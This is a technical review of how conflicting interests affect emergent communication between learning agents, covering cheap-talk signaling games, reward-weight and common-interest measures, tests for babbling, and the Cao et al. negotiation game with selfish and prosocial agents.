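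Even a sender that weighs both payoffs equally may be able to convey at most two intervals to a selfish receiver. If only the sender mixes payoffs, full revelation on a continuous scale requires $w = 1$. If both agents mix, raising $w$ above 0.5 brings the conflict back. At $w = 1$ they have exchanged targets, so the gap is 0.3 in the other direction and only babbling remains. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoided weights above 0.5 because a nearly selfless agent may learn to hurt itself by more than it helps its partner.

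Informativeness rises unevenly as $w$ increases. When both agents mix, a second interval becomes possible at $w = 1/12$, a third at about 0.36, a fourth at 0.43 and a fifth at 0.46. Between $w = 0.1$ and $w = 0.35$ the maximum stays at two intervals, but their lengths become more even, going from 0.02 and 0.98 to 0.32 and 0.68. The change is more abrupt in the six-state game, where raising $w$ from 0.3 to 0.35 lifts the highest possible normalised mutual information from 0.56 to 1, and raising $w$ further to 0.5 adds nothing.

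Equal increases in the bias $b$ also have unequal effects. In the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the ceiling on information falls much more when $b$ rises from 0.04 to 0.08 than when it rises from 0.08 to 0.12.

The gap that a given reward weight produces also depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying the sender's payoffs by ten does not change what selfish agents want. But if both agents then use $w = 0.25$, the sender's payoffs outweigh the receiver's in both mixtures. The gap is then about 0.06 instead of 0.15, which raises the maximum number of intervals from two to three.

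Mixing the agents' rewards changes actions as well as messages. With $b = 0.3$ and no channel, a selfish receiver chooses 0.5 and the sender's average loss is 0.173. At $w = 0.5$, still with no channel, the receiver chooses 0.65 and the sender's loss falls to 0.106. If rewards improve after mixing, an experimenter needs a no-communication baseline with the same weights to tell whether messages contributed.

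The smallest weights may matter most when the sender's own payoff doesn't depend on the state, as with a seller who wants a sale whatever the product's quality. Informative equilibria can exist in such games if the sender is exactly indifferent between messages. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) proves that these equilibria are fragile, because even tiny private variations in the sender's tastes give it a favourite message that it sends in every state. Adding a small state-dependent term of the right kind to the sender's payoff can make some of them robust. A weight $w$ on the receiver's payoff makes the sender's reward depend on the state, so raising $w$ slightly above 0 could change what communication is possible even though it barely changes the gap in payoffs.

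### Sorting random games by common interest

Target shifts and reward weights both vary the conflict within a chosen game, so the results could be peculiar to that game. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) instead drew payoff tables at random and tested how well a simple index of common interest predicts communication.

Their games have three equally likely states, three messages and three acts. In each state, the index compares how the sender and the receiver rank every pair of acts and counts the pairs on which they disagree, which gives a number from 0 to 3. If $\bar\tau$ is the average count over the three states, the index is

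$$C = 1 - \frac{\bar\tau}{3}.$$

For example, if the counts are 2, 0 and 2, the average is 4/3 and $C$ is about 0.56. $C$ has ten possible values, from 0 (rankings reversed in every state) to 1 (rankings identical in every state).

For each value of $C$, they generated 1,500 games whose 18 payoffs were random whole numbers from 0 to 99. An algorithm then searched each game for a Nash equilibrium in which the receiver's acts carry information about the state. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with $C$, from a very small minority at 0 to a large majority at 1. The algorithm can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher.

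Even at $C = 1$, the share of games with informative equilibria stayed below 100%. In about one game in nine, the same act is best in every state, so the receiver can ignore the sender and lose nothing. Because common interest helps only if the receiver needs information, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez also measured how much each agent's ranking of acts changes from state to state. Informative equilibria were rare when the receiver's ranking changed little.

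An equilibrium may exist but be hard to reach. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, tested this by modeling evolution instead of individual learning. Each game had a population of senders and one of receivers, and strategies that earned more than average became more common. They again used 1,500 games for each value of $C$, started each game from 1,000 random population mixes, and checked after 1,000 units of time whether acts carried more than a thousandth of a bit of information about the state.

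The share of runs that ended with communication also rose steadily with $C$. Across the ten values of $C$, this share had a correlation of 0.999 with the share of games that had an informative equilibrium. This is good evidence that the static analysis predicts evolutionary outcomes on average, but much weaker evidence that it predicts the outcome of any single game, because the correlation compares only ten averages.

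Communication also survived in at most about 2% of the runs with $C = 0$. None of these runs settled into an informative equilibrium. In many of them, the receivers learned to use the messages against the senders, the senders changed their code to exploit the receivers' new responses, and the cycle repeated. In one game, the amount of information kept cycling between 0.67 and 0.69 bits. The lowest value of $C$ at which any run evolved towards an informative equilibrium was 0.22.

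These cycles are easily disrupted. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added a small rate of random mutation, no run with $C = 0$ ended with communication. Exploration may well have the same effect on learning agents, because it also keeps them trying every strategy.

### Same index, different outcomes

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a game with $C = 0$ that still has an informative equilibrium. The first two columns of numbers below list its payoffs for states 1, 2 and 3. The last column replaces the sender's payoffs with 6 minus the receiver's, so one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss.

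| Act | Receiver | Sender, original game | Sender, constant-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5, 4, 1 | 5, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 5 |
| A2 | 0, 6, 0 | 6, 0, 3 | 6, 0, 6 |
| A3 | 6, 0, 3 | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 6, 3 |

The sender ranks the acts in the same order in both versions, and the receiver's payoffs are the same in both, so $C = 0$ for each. In the original game, the sender can send x in state 1, y in state 3, and x or y with equal probability in state 2. The receiver responds to x with A1, and to y with A2 with probability 2/3 and A3 with probability 1/3. Neither can gain by changing strategy. In state 1 the receiver would rather choose A3, but x sometimes comes from state 2, where A3 would earn it nothing. The acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

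The constant-sum version has no informative equilibrium. A receiver that knows nothing has only one best act, A1. In a constant-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one player is a best response to any equilibrium strategy for the other. The receiver's equilibrium strategy must therefore be a best response to a sender that babbles with all three messages, so the receiver answers every message with A1.

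The 0.67 bits of information in the original game don't raise either agent's average reward. The sender earns 3 on average and the receiver 10/3, the same as if the receiver ignored the messages and always chose A1. The receiver could switch to doing that without losing reward, and the information would disappear.

Two games with $C = 2/3$ can differ even more. In the first, the agents agree on the best act in every state, a different act is best in each state, and the agents rank the other two acts in opposite orders. Full revelation is an equilibrium because the sender always gets its favourite act. The second is a version of the Crawford–Sobel game with three states and three acts, at 0, 0.5 and 1, and a bias of 0.6. This game also has $C = 2/3$ if a tie doesn't count as a disagreement, but babbling is its only equilibrium outcome. A sender in state 0.5 always wants the highest act, so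 it would send any message that identified state 1.

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith tried to improve the index by giving extra weight to agreement on the best act, but found that this made it less predictive across their random games. An index can therefore help predict what usually happens across many games and still fail to capture the feature that determines the outcome of a particular game.

The three controls also differ in what they take for granted and in how much conflict they can create:

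| Control | What it requires | No conflict | Most conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target shift $b$ | A common scale of actions | 0 | On a line, the sender always wants the highest action |
| Reward weight $w$, from 0 to 0.5, both agents mixing | Payoffs in comparable units | 0.5 | Whatever conflict the original game has, at 0 |
| Common-interest index $C$ | Only rankings of outcomes | 1 | Opposite rankings in every state, at 0 |

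The label "selfish" doesn't specify how much two agents' rewards conflict. Two selfish agents with a bias of 0.01 want almost the same thing, while two with a bias of 0.3 cannot communicate in equilibrium. In the negotiation game of Cao and colleagues, the conflict varies from round to round because the values of the items are random. Two selfish agents that value different items can both get nearly everything they want, but if they value the same items, one agent's gain is largely the other's loss.

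## Telling informative messages from babbling

When two selfish agents finish training and their messages look like noise, an experimenter has to check that the messages are uninformative before blaming the agents' incentives, and every available measure is incomplete. The experimenter also has to rule out other explanations, because agents with identical rewards sometimes babble too.

### Signaling without listening, and listening without signaling

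Communication requires a sender whose messages depend on the state and a receiver whose actions depend on the messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call these two properties positive signaling and positive listening. One might expect signaling to imply listening, since a sender gains nothing by informing a receiver that ignores it. The two-state game shows that neither implies the other:

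| Sender | Receiver | Normalised mutual information | Causal influence, in bits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→x, B→y | x→A, y→B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A→x, B→y | always A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x or y at random | x→A, y→B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x or y at random | always A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A→x, B→y | x→B, y→A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Mutual information here depends only on the sender, and causal influence, defined below, only on the receiver. An experimenter needs to measure both, because messages achieve nothing if the receiver always guesses A or the sender picks x and y at random, even if the other agent uses the code perfectly. The experimenter also needs to measure the reward, because agents that signal and listen perfectly still score 0 if they have learned opposite codes.

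### Mutual information and the value of a message

Normalised mutual information is

$$\frac{H(s)-H(s\mid m)}{H(s)},$$

where $H(s)$ is the entropy of the state, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $H(s\mid m)$ is the average entropy that remains once the message is known. Condorelli and Furlan calculate it from the sender's final message probabilities alone. They note that when all states are equally likely, it gives the same weight to information about every part of the scale, whatever that information is worth.

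Calvano and colleagues give an example in which it is worth nothing. Suppose the state is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with equal probability, and the receiver has the usual squared loss. The sender uses x for 0 and 1, and y for the three states in between. It therefore sends x 40% of the time and y 60% of the time, and since the state fully determines the message, the mutual information is

$$0.4\log_2\frac{1}{0.4} + 0.6\log_2\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}.$$

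The state's entropy is $\log_2 5$, about 2.32 bits, so the normalised figure is 0.42. But the states 0 and 1 average 0.5, and so do the states 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the receiver's best action is 0.5 after either message, the same as with no message.

A different grouping with the same mutual information is very useful. If the sender uses x for 0 and 0.25 and y for the other three states, the receiver chooses 0.125 or 0.75, and its average loss falls from 0.125 to about 0.031. Calvano and colleagues capture this difference with a second measure, the share of the babbling loss that the messages remove:

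$$U = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-\mathbb{E}[s\mid m])^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}.$$

$U$ is 0 for the code that groups 0 with 1, and 0.75 for the code that groups neighbours.

The code is worthless only for this receiver, because the value of information always depends on the decision it is used for. If the receiver instead earned 1 for naming the exact state, the message would raise its success rate from 0.2 to 0.4.

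A sender whose two messages both lead the receiver to choose 0.5 has no reason to prefer either, so the worthless code is an equilibrium at any bias. The same is true in Condorelli and Furlan's game with six states, where using one message for 0 and 1 and another for the rest gives a normalised mutual information of 0.36. Two agents with a bias of 0.4 could therefore score 0.36 in equilibrium, even though no equilibrium at that bias lets the messages change the receiver's action. The ceilings on mutual information in the earlier tables apply only to messages that affect what the receiver does. An experimenter who finds a higher figure should calculate $U$ before concluding that the agents communicate more than the theory allows.

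### Reward with and without a channel

The most common measure is the reward gain, the average reward with a channel minus the no-communication baseline. In a pure signaling game, a positive gain is strong evidence that the messages are informative, because the sender can affect the reward only through them. The evidence is weaker in games where both agents also move, collect things or bargain.

Lowe and colleagues warn that cutting the channel after training gives an unreliable baseline, because neural networks often fail when their input changes, even if the missing part carried nothing useful. They recommend training a separate pair with no channel from the start. But Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the extra capacity that comes with a channel may help a network learn even without communication. Training a pair whose messages always arrive scrambled avoids both problems, because the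 networks are the same size as those being tested and their input doesn't change after training.

A channel can also raise reward without informing another agent. In *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, Nunley (2026) evolved pairs of simulated agents that had to avoid a predator and could hear their own calls. Among 112 agents with perfect scores, 20% depended on hearing their own call to keep fleeing. Muting these agents would hurt their performance even if their partners had never listened.

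Conversely, a gain of zero doesn't prove that the messages are noise, since a pair may coordinate by a fixed convention and do as well without messages as with them. Success also doesn't prove that the agents interpret messages in the same way. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) question that inference in *Successful Misunderstandings*, using a signaling game in which the players observe nothing in common except the signal and the outcome. When interests conflict, the experimenter should also report the gain separately for each agent, since a total can hide a loss to one of them.

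### Probe classifiers

A probe classifier is a separate model that the experimenter trains to predict some hidden fact from the messages. Cao and colleagues used probes to predict their negotiating agents' hidden item values and the proposals the agents accepted, and compared the results with a random baseline. They found no meaningful information in the selfish agents' messages.

A probe that beats its baseline on new data shows that the messages contain the information, but not that the receiver can read it, because the probe is trained on the right answers while the receiver learns only from its reward. A probe's failure is harder to interpret. The probe may be too simple for the code, have too few examples, or be trained to predict the wrong fact, or an agent may be hiding its proposal on purpose.

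The baseline should include everything else the receiver can see, because a message that perfectly predicts the sender's next move is redundant if the receiver could have predicted that move without it.

### The causal influence of messages

To measure listening directly, an experimenter can hold everything else the receiver sees fixed, substitute one message for another, and record how the receiver's action probabilities change. Lowe and colleagues call the resulting measure the causal influence of communication. In a situation where the receiver's other observations are $o$, it is

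$$\sum_m q(m)\sum_a \pi(a\mid o,m)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\sum_{m'}q(m')\,\pi(a\mid o,m')},$$

where $\pi$ gives the receiver's action probabilities and $q(m)$ is the probability of substituting message $m$. The experimenter then averages this over many situations. In the five-state example it is zero, because a receiver that responds optimally takes the same action after x and y.

The calculation must be done within each situation before averaging. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, pools all situations and measures whether particular messages tend to accompany particular actions. Lowe and colleagues describe a sender that always announces its move truthfully and a receiver that always chooses the best reply. If the payoffs are new each round, the best reply to a given announcement varies between two actions. Over many rounds, both actions become equally common after each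 announcement, so the measure comes to zero even though the receiver relies on every message.

The main experiment by Lowe and colleagues shows that messages can look informative even when the agents receiving them ignore them. Two agents trained with REINFORCE played games in which a table of payoffs set each agent's reward for every pair of moves. Each round used a new random table, and the agents' interests partly conflicted. Both agents saw both sets of payoffs, exchanged messages and then moved at the same time. Lowe and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each agent's message and its own next move. In games with two moves each, it was about 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages. One agent's messages visibly corresponded to its next moves.

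However, substituting different messages hardly ever changed what the other agent did. The causal influence was within 2% of the value it takes when messages have no effect in 89% of the two-move games and 99.9% of the games with eight moves each. Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs, replacing their messages with random symbols before they reached the other agent. These agents still announced their moves just as clearly, at 0.198.

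This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its message and its move, so information that distinguished one move from another also leaked into the message. When Lowe and colleagues gave the two tasks separate networks, the figure dropped to about 0.03. Probes also predicted the opponent's move about as well from the payoff tables alone as from the tables and the message together, which explains why the receivers lost nothing by ignoring the messages.

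Causal influence is also an imperfect measure, because it is high even when a receiver follows random symbols, as in the two-state game. The basic version covers only the receiver's next action, so it misses a message that first changes behaviour ten steps later.

### Why messages may be uninformative

Even when all these measures indicate that two agents are babbling, the cause could be any of three things. Their interests may conflict too much for any useful code to last. Both agents may benefit from a code but have failed to learn one. Or the receiver may already know enough to choose well.

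To check whether the receiver needs the information, the experimenter can give it the true state directly and train it again. If its reward doesn't rise, it doesn't need the information. If its reward does rise, the experimenter can look for an informative equilibrium. This can be done by calculation in a small game, such as the Crawford–Sobel model. In a larger game, the experimenter can give both agents a working code, freeze one while the other keeps learning, and then swap their roles. Low-ability Sally, facing a firm that believed her, would soon switch to claiming high ability, which would reveal the conflict. If neither agent can gain by abandoning the code, and the receiver earns more with it than without it, then two agents that babble in the same game have failed to learn.

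The result of this test depends on which code is tried. With a bias of 0.08 on a continuous scale, a sender would abandon a fully honest code but not one that divides the scale into the right three intervals. An experimenter who tried only the fully honest code would wrongly conclude that the conflict ruled out communication, so it helps to test coarser codes too.

### Failure to learn a code that would help both agents

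*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) studied this failure in agents that shared the same reward. In the simplest task, each agent saw an image of a different handwritten digit. The sender could send one of 20 symbols, and the receiver had to name the sum of the two digits. Both received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Without communication, the receiver has to guess which of ten digits the sender saw, so its average reward is 0.1 at best. In all 50 runs with ordinary REINFORCE, the agents ended at about 0.1.

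The urn learners in the two-state game always found a code because the two states were equally likely, so even the slightest accidental link between a message and a state was enough to change the receiver's guess. Suppose instead that A has a probability of 0.6, and that an untrained sender sends y 45% of the time in state A and 55% of the time in state B. After y, the probability of A is still 0.55. The receiver should guess A whatever it hears, so the sender gets no reward for strengthening the link. Eccles and colleagues argue that babbling can be stable for this reason whenever there is a single best way to act without messages. They add that the usual exploration bonus makes the problem worse by pushing the sender back towards random symbols.

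To address this, they added a training objective for one or both agents. The signaling objective rewards the sender for using all its symbols overall while being more predictable in any given situation. Directly maximising the mutual information worked poorly, so they aimed for an intermediate level of predictability. The listening objective rewards the receiver for acting differently when it sees a message than when it doesn't. Neither objective specifies what a symbol should mean.

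They also tested the objectives in Treasure Hunt, a maze game in which one agent can find the treasure but not reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search for it. The table shows how many runs ended with a reward above what agents could achieve without communicating:

| Added objective | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signaling | 98% | 84% |
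| Both | 100% | 94% |

Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent in the digit task could gain from the channel if its partner's behaviour stayed fixed. The receiver's potential gain is the extra reward from reading the current messages perfectly, and the sender's is the extra reward from choosing the best messages for the current receiver rather than random ones. Without an added objective, both stayed low throughout training, so neither agent had much incentive to change. With the listening objective, the sender's potential gain rose first, and the receiver's rose once the sender had started to use the channel. The signaling objective reversed this order. This is good evidence that the agents were stuck because each could gain little until the other changed.

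Agents that escaped babbling did not always learn a good code. In a typical successful Treasure Hunt run, the first agent reported only on the rightmost of four tunnels and left its partner to search the others. The partner did use the reports. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the messages with the symbol for one tunnel, the partner reached that tunnel in about 36 steps, compared with 101 normally.

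*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewarded agents for causal influence. A sender earned a bonus when its message shifted another agent's action probabilities away from their average over alternative messages. The agents otherwise pursued their own rewards in two social dilemmas, Cleanup and Harvest, where they gathered apples and did better as a group if they cooperated. The bonus led to higher collective reward and more consistent messages. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the choice of messages on the bonus alone.

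Jaques and colleagues argue that messages that earn this bonus must be useful, because the receiver learns only from its own reward and is free to ignore them. They found that agents who were more influenced by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is only moderate evidence, because more capable agents might both respond more to messages and collect more apples. They acknowledge that the argument relies on repeated interaction, in which a sender that lies loses its influence. A sender that meets each receiver only once might have no reason to be reliable.

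Eccles and colleagues tried an influence bonus on their own tasks and found no significant benefit. On the digit sums, none of 50 runs succeeded. They argue that the most influential message for a given receiver may be unrelated to what the sender sees. If the receiver reacts most strongly to x, the sender can earn the bonus by sending x every time. The two results may differ because the tasks do, but in general influence alone isn't enough to produce a code.

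Bonuses like these are also a poor way to test how much agents can communicate when their interests conflict. Rewarding a selfish sender for being informative or influential changes its incentives, so a code that appears under the bonus might not persist without it. Eccles and colleagues studied only agents with a shared reward. They warn that both signaling and listening can leave an agent open to exploitation when interests differ.

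Later work has found other ways learning can fail. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents first have to discover where they can communicate, for instance at a working phone booth in a maze. A bonus for being at the booth helped them find it, but they then often took actions there that sent no message. Maximising the mutual information between one agent's actions and the other's observations led them to send messages, though the messages did not yet mean anything. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) models a population that learns from feedback and identifies conditions under which communicating and not communicating are both stable. Under these conditions, a population may begin to communicate only through a chance fluctuation. The outcome also depends on the learning rule, since Calvano and colleagues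 proved that babbling does not last for one kind of learner.

### Information the receiver does not need

*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) varied the receiver's need for information while keeping the agents' interests identical. Pairs of simulated e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, had to find a feeding zone that they could detect only by driving over it. Each robot could emit a one-bit signal, and its partner could sense its direction and strength. An evolutionary algorithm selected the robots' neural controllers by the average share of time the pair spent on the food. Both robots in a pair had the same genes, and signaling itself was not rewarded.

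In one run, the robots also had a compass that pointed to the food. Signaling died out by generation 90, and the pair spent 93% of its time on the food. The compass made the signal redundant, much as the visible payoff tables did in the games of Lowe and colleagues.

Robots without a compass came to use the signal in two of three runs. One pair signaled almost only when on the food, so the signal meant something like "food here". Another pair used it as a beacon, signaling almost constantly while off the food and with some interruptions while on it. The third pair never signaled, and its robots searched separately. All three pairs spent between 57% and 60% of the time on the food, so in this small arena the silent pair did about as well as the pairs that signaled.

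Montes-Gonzalez also evolved three pairs in a larger arena, where finding food alone was harder, and again two signaled and one didn't:

| Strategy in the large arena | Normal signal | Signal switched off | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Food here" signal | 0.551 | 0.378 | 0.328 |
| No signal | 0.387 | 0.389 | 0.387 |
| Beacon | 0.229 | 0.082 | 0.029 |

The silent pair now scored well below the pair with the "food here" signal. Its robots needed the information and had no incentive to withhold it, so they were most likely silent because evolution failed to find the signal. Each strategy had only one run, so some of the gap could be due to luck in how well the robots learned to search.

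An ablation measures how much trained agents depend on their messages. Finding out whether the agents are better off for having developed those messages requires a comparison with agents that never communicated. For example, switching off the beacon pair's signal cut the pair's score by almost two thirds. Part of that drop may come from removing an input that was nearly always on, but randomising the direction, which leaves the signal on, hurt the pair even more. Even with its signal, though, the beacon pair did worse than the silent pair.

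Aligned rewards do not guarantee informative messages. If two selfish agents babble, the experimenter should also train a pair with a shared reward, using the same networks, channel and learning method. If that pair also babbles, the selfish agents' babbling is not evidence of conflict. If the shared-reward pair communicates, the difference in rewards mattered, although it may only have made an informative equilibrium harder to find.

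## Selfish and prosocial agents in the negotiation game

Much of the case that selfish agents cannot learn to use cheap talk rests on the negotiation game of Cao and colleagues. Jaques and colleagues, for example, cited it later the same year as evidence that self-interested agents do not use a cheap-talk channel effectively. However, the game's rules can leave one of the two selfish agents with nothing to gain from talking.

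### How a negotiation works

Each round starts with a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent also gets a random value for one unit of each type. Both agents see the pool, but neither sees the other's values, so each has information that could be useful to the other.

Agents A and B take turns, with A going first. On its turn, an agent proposes a division of the pool and can also send a string of arbitrary symbols. It can instead accept its partner's latest proposal, which ends the round. Proposals are binding once accepted, but the symbols are cheap talk and commit the sender to nothing. If the turns run out before either agent accepts, both get nothing. The limit varies at random between 4 and 10 turns. If both agents knew which turn was the last, whoever made the final proposal could demand nearly everything, because the partner would otherwise get nothing.

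The experimenters can open or close each channel separately. When the proposal channel is closed, the agents still make proposals and can accept them without seeing them.

Suppose the pool holds two peppers, three cherries and one strawberry. One unit of each is worth 6, 2 and 4 to A, and 3, 5 and 2 to B. The whole pool is worth 22 to A and 23 to B, and the best joint value is 31, with the cherries going to B and everything else to A. As described earlier, the scores below are scaled by the value of the whole pool for selfish agents and by the best joint value for prosocial ones.

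| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | A's selfish score | B's selfish score | Prosocial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes everything | 22 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 |
| A leaves two cherries | 18 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| A leaves all three cherries | 16 | 15 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agent A would leave B all the cherries if it were prosocial. If it were selfish, it would rather keep them but would still prefer any of these divisions to no agreement.

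### What the pairs achieved

Cao and colleagues measured each pair's joint reward as a share of the best joint value. The last column below is this report's own calculation, which assumes that B always accepts A's proposal without seeing it.

| Pair | Channel | Joint reward | Simple calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | None | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Selfish | Cheap talk only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Prosocial | None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
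| Prosocial | Cheap talk only | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The calculation treats each item's value to each agent as an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. A selfish agent A takes the whole pool and gets an average value of 1/2 per item. The best division gives each item to the agent that values it more, and the larger of two such draws averages 2/3. Taking everything therefore achieves 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 0.75, of the best division's value.

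A prosocial A that knows nothing about B's values should keep the items it values above 1/2 and leave the rest. Half the time it keeps an item, worth 3/4 to A on average, and half the time it leaves one, worth 1/2 to B on average. The average is therefore 5/8 per item, or 0.94 of the best possible average. If A learns B's values from B, it can find the best division.

This agreement suggests how to read the results, though it doesn't prove that the agents behaved this way. Most of the difference between selfish and prosocial pairs was present even without messages. Prosocial pairs could do well without communicating because an agent's own values are a good guide to which items it should give up. Cheap talk added only 0.04, but there was only 0.05 left to gain.

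The probe classifiers gave similar results. They recovered agent B's values 81% of the time from the messages of prosocial pairs and 25% of the time from those of selfish pairs, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Only one agent in a prosocial pair needs to reveal its values, because its partner then knows both sets and can work out the best division alone.

### Why a selfish agent has little to say

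Under these rules, a useful code seems unlikely to last between selfish agents when cheap talk is the only open channel. A hidden proposal can't affect whether the partner accepts it, so a selfish agent never does worse by claiming the whole pool. It could use its symbols to say that it had left the cherries, but it would want its partner to believe this whatever it had proposed. The partner therefore has no reason to believe the claim, which is the same problem low-ability Sally faced.

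Revealing its own values doesn't help B either. A selfish A that intends to take everything has no use for them, except perhaps when an item is worth nothing to A. B gets nothing by accepting a proposal that gives A everything, but it also gets nothing if time runs out, and A's exploration will occasionally leave B something. B could hold out for a greedy proposal of its own, but that works only if A gives in first.

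Selfish agents in this version of the game therefore have no useful code to learn. Equilibrium theory predicts their near-random messages, so the messages are poor evidence that REINFORCE failed to find a code that would have benefited both agents.

When proposals are visible, B can refuse a greedy one and wait for a better one, so A has a reason to leave B something. Cao and colleagues found that selfish agents could use this proposal channel to negotiate fairly.

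### A community of different partners

Cao and colleagues also had one agent negotiate with a community whose members differed in how prosocial they were. The agent negotiated better when it could identify its partner. One reason may be that a prosocial partner's messages are more trustworthy than a selfish partner's. If a prosocial partner asks for cherries, that is good evidence that it values them highly, while a selfish partner might ask for them regardless of how much it values them. An agent that can't tell the two apart has to respond to both requests in the same way.

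A language formed in only one of the community settings. Having some prosocial partners around was evidently not enough in general.

### From two kinds of reward to a general claim

Cao and colleagues concluded that their results suggest cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Selfish pairs earned no more with cheap talk than without it, and their messages revealed almost nothing.
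2. Prosocial pairs earned more with cheap talk, and their messages did reveal an agent's values.
3. Selfish pairs could bargain when they saw each other's proposals, so they were not simply incapable of negotiating.
4. The selfish and prosocial pairs played the same game and differed only in their rewards.

These premises support the claim that changing the reward made cheap talk useful in this game. Communication may be unusually hard for selfish agents in this particular game, so the result doesn't establish that language always needs cooperation. An experiment with only two reward settings also can't show how much agents must value their partner's reward for cheap talk to become useful.

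Cao and colleagues conjectured that the selfish agents failed because the game isn't iterated, so an agent that misleads its partner in one round faces no consequences in the next. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the idea that longer interactions can help. In one example, a language-model agent playing Trust-and-Split, a division game that requires communication, punished an opponent that made a greedy proposal, then went back to cooperating once the opponent cooperated.

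Those agents learned this through Advantage Alignment, a training method that takes the opponent's expected gains into account. Ordinary reinforcement learning had worked poorly. Defectors could still exploit the agents to some extent, earning 30.0 on average while they earned 26.2. The result is therefore consistent with the conjecture but doesn't show that repetition alone would have been enough for the original selfish negotiators.

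Selfish learners can also divide items badly even when they have no private values to communicate. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used a version of the negotiation game in which both agents could see all the values. In one setting, an item was worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Both agents would have done well if each had taken what it valued most, but ordinary selfish learners bid high for everything and got low returns against copies of themselves. A low joint reward is weak evidence of a failure to communicate, because it may come entirely from how the agents bargain.

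### A negotiator that does better in silence

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues revisited the negotiation game and could not reproduce the selfish cheap-talk result. They also found that agent A dominated when the agents could not communicate, so A had little to gain from a working channel. A's dominance fits the calculation above, in which one selfish agent takes the whole pool.

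A masking test showed the same imbalance, with agent A hiding its proposal and B revealing its own. A benefits from secrecy because seeing a greedy proposal would give B a reason to refuse. B gains little from A's hidden proposals and has more to gain by showing A an offer that A might accept.

When the rule for ending a negotiation was then changed, selfish agents, which each pursue only their own reward, did learn to communicate. A shared reward is therefore not necessary for agents to learn to communicate.

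From this they drew a condition for a fair test, which is that each agent must be able to do better with communication than without it. If $U_i^{\text{talk}}$ and $U_i^{\text{silence}}$ are agent $i$'s average rewards in the two cases, the condition is

$$U_A^{\text{talk}} > U_A^{\text{silence}} \quad\text{and}\quad U_B^{\text{talk}} > U_B^{\text{silence}}.$$

A higher joint reward doesn't satisfy this condition. In the worked example, moving from "A takes everything" to the best joint division raises the total from 22 to 31, but A's own value falls from 22 to 16, so a selfish A would rather stay silent.

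Now suppose that, without communication, A and B each end up with the whole pool half the time. A then averages 11 and B averages 11.5. The best joint division gives them 16 and 15, so both would gain from a code that led to it. The agents are as selfish as before and value the items the same way. Only the outcome without communication has changed, and that depends on the rules of the negotiation.

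Agents may fail to find a code even when both can gain from it, as the agents with a shared reward did in the digit-sum task of Eccles and colleagues. The possibility of mutual gain only rules out a lack of incentive as the explanation for silence.

### What a sweep of the reward weight should show

The obvious next experiment is to train negotiators at several reward weights between selfish and prosocial. Few such experiments exist, but the earlier calculation extends to these weights and gives a rough idea of the likely results.

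If A puts weight $w$ on B's payoff, it should keep an item when $(1-w)v_A > w v_B$, where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the item's values to the two agents. In the worked example, a cherry is worth 2 to A and 5 to B, so an informed A gives up the cherries once $w$ passes 2/7, or about 0.29. If A doesn't know B's values, it has to use their average instead. With uniform values and blind acceptance, the expected joint rewards are:

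| Weight $w$ | A doesn't know B's values | A knows B's values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column gives an upper limit on what cheap talk could achieve at each weight. Below $w = 0.5$, B wants some items that A would rather keep, so B has a reason to exaggerate their value. Real messages would probably carry less information than is assumed in that column.

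Most of the improvement comes from A being more generous, so joint reward would rise steadily with $w$ even if the agents never used a message.

### Three reward settings in a related game

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) varied how closely players' incentives aligned in Deal or No Deal. In this game, two players discuss how to divide books, hats and balls, then submit private proposals. They score only if the proposals are compatible. Each player's reward was its own item score plus $\lambda$ times its partner's. Liao et al. noted that $\lambda$ could vary smoothly, but tested only 0 (selfish), 1 (prosocial) and −1 (strictly competitive).

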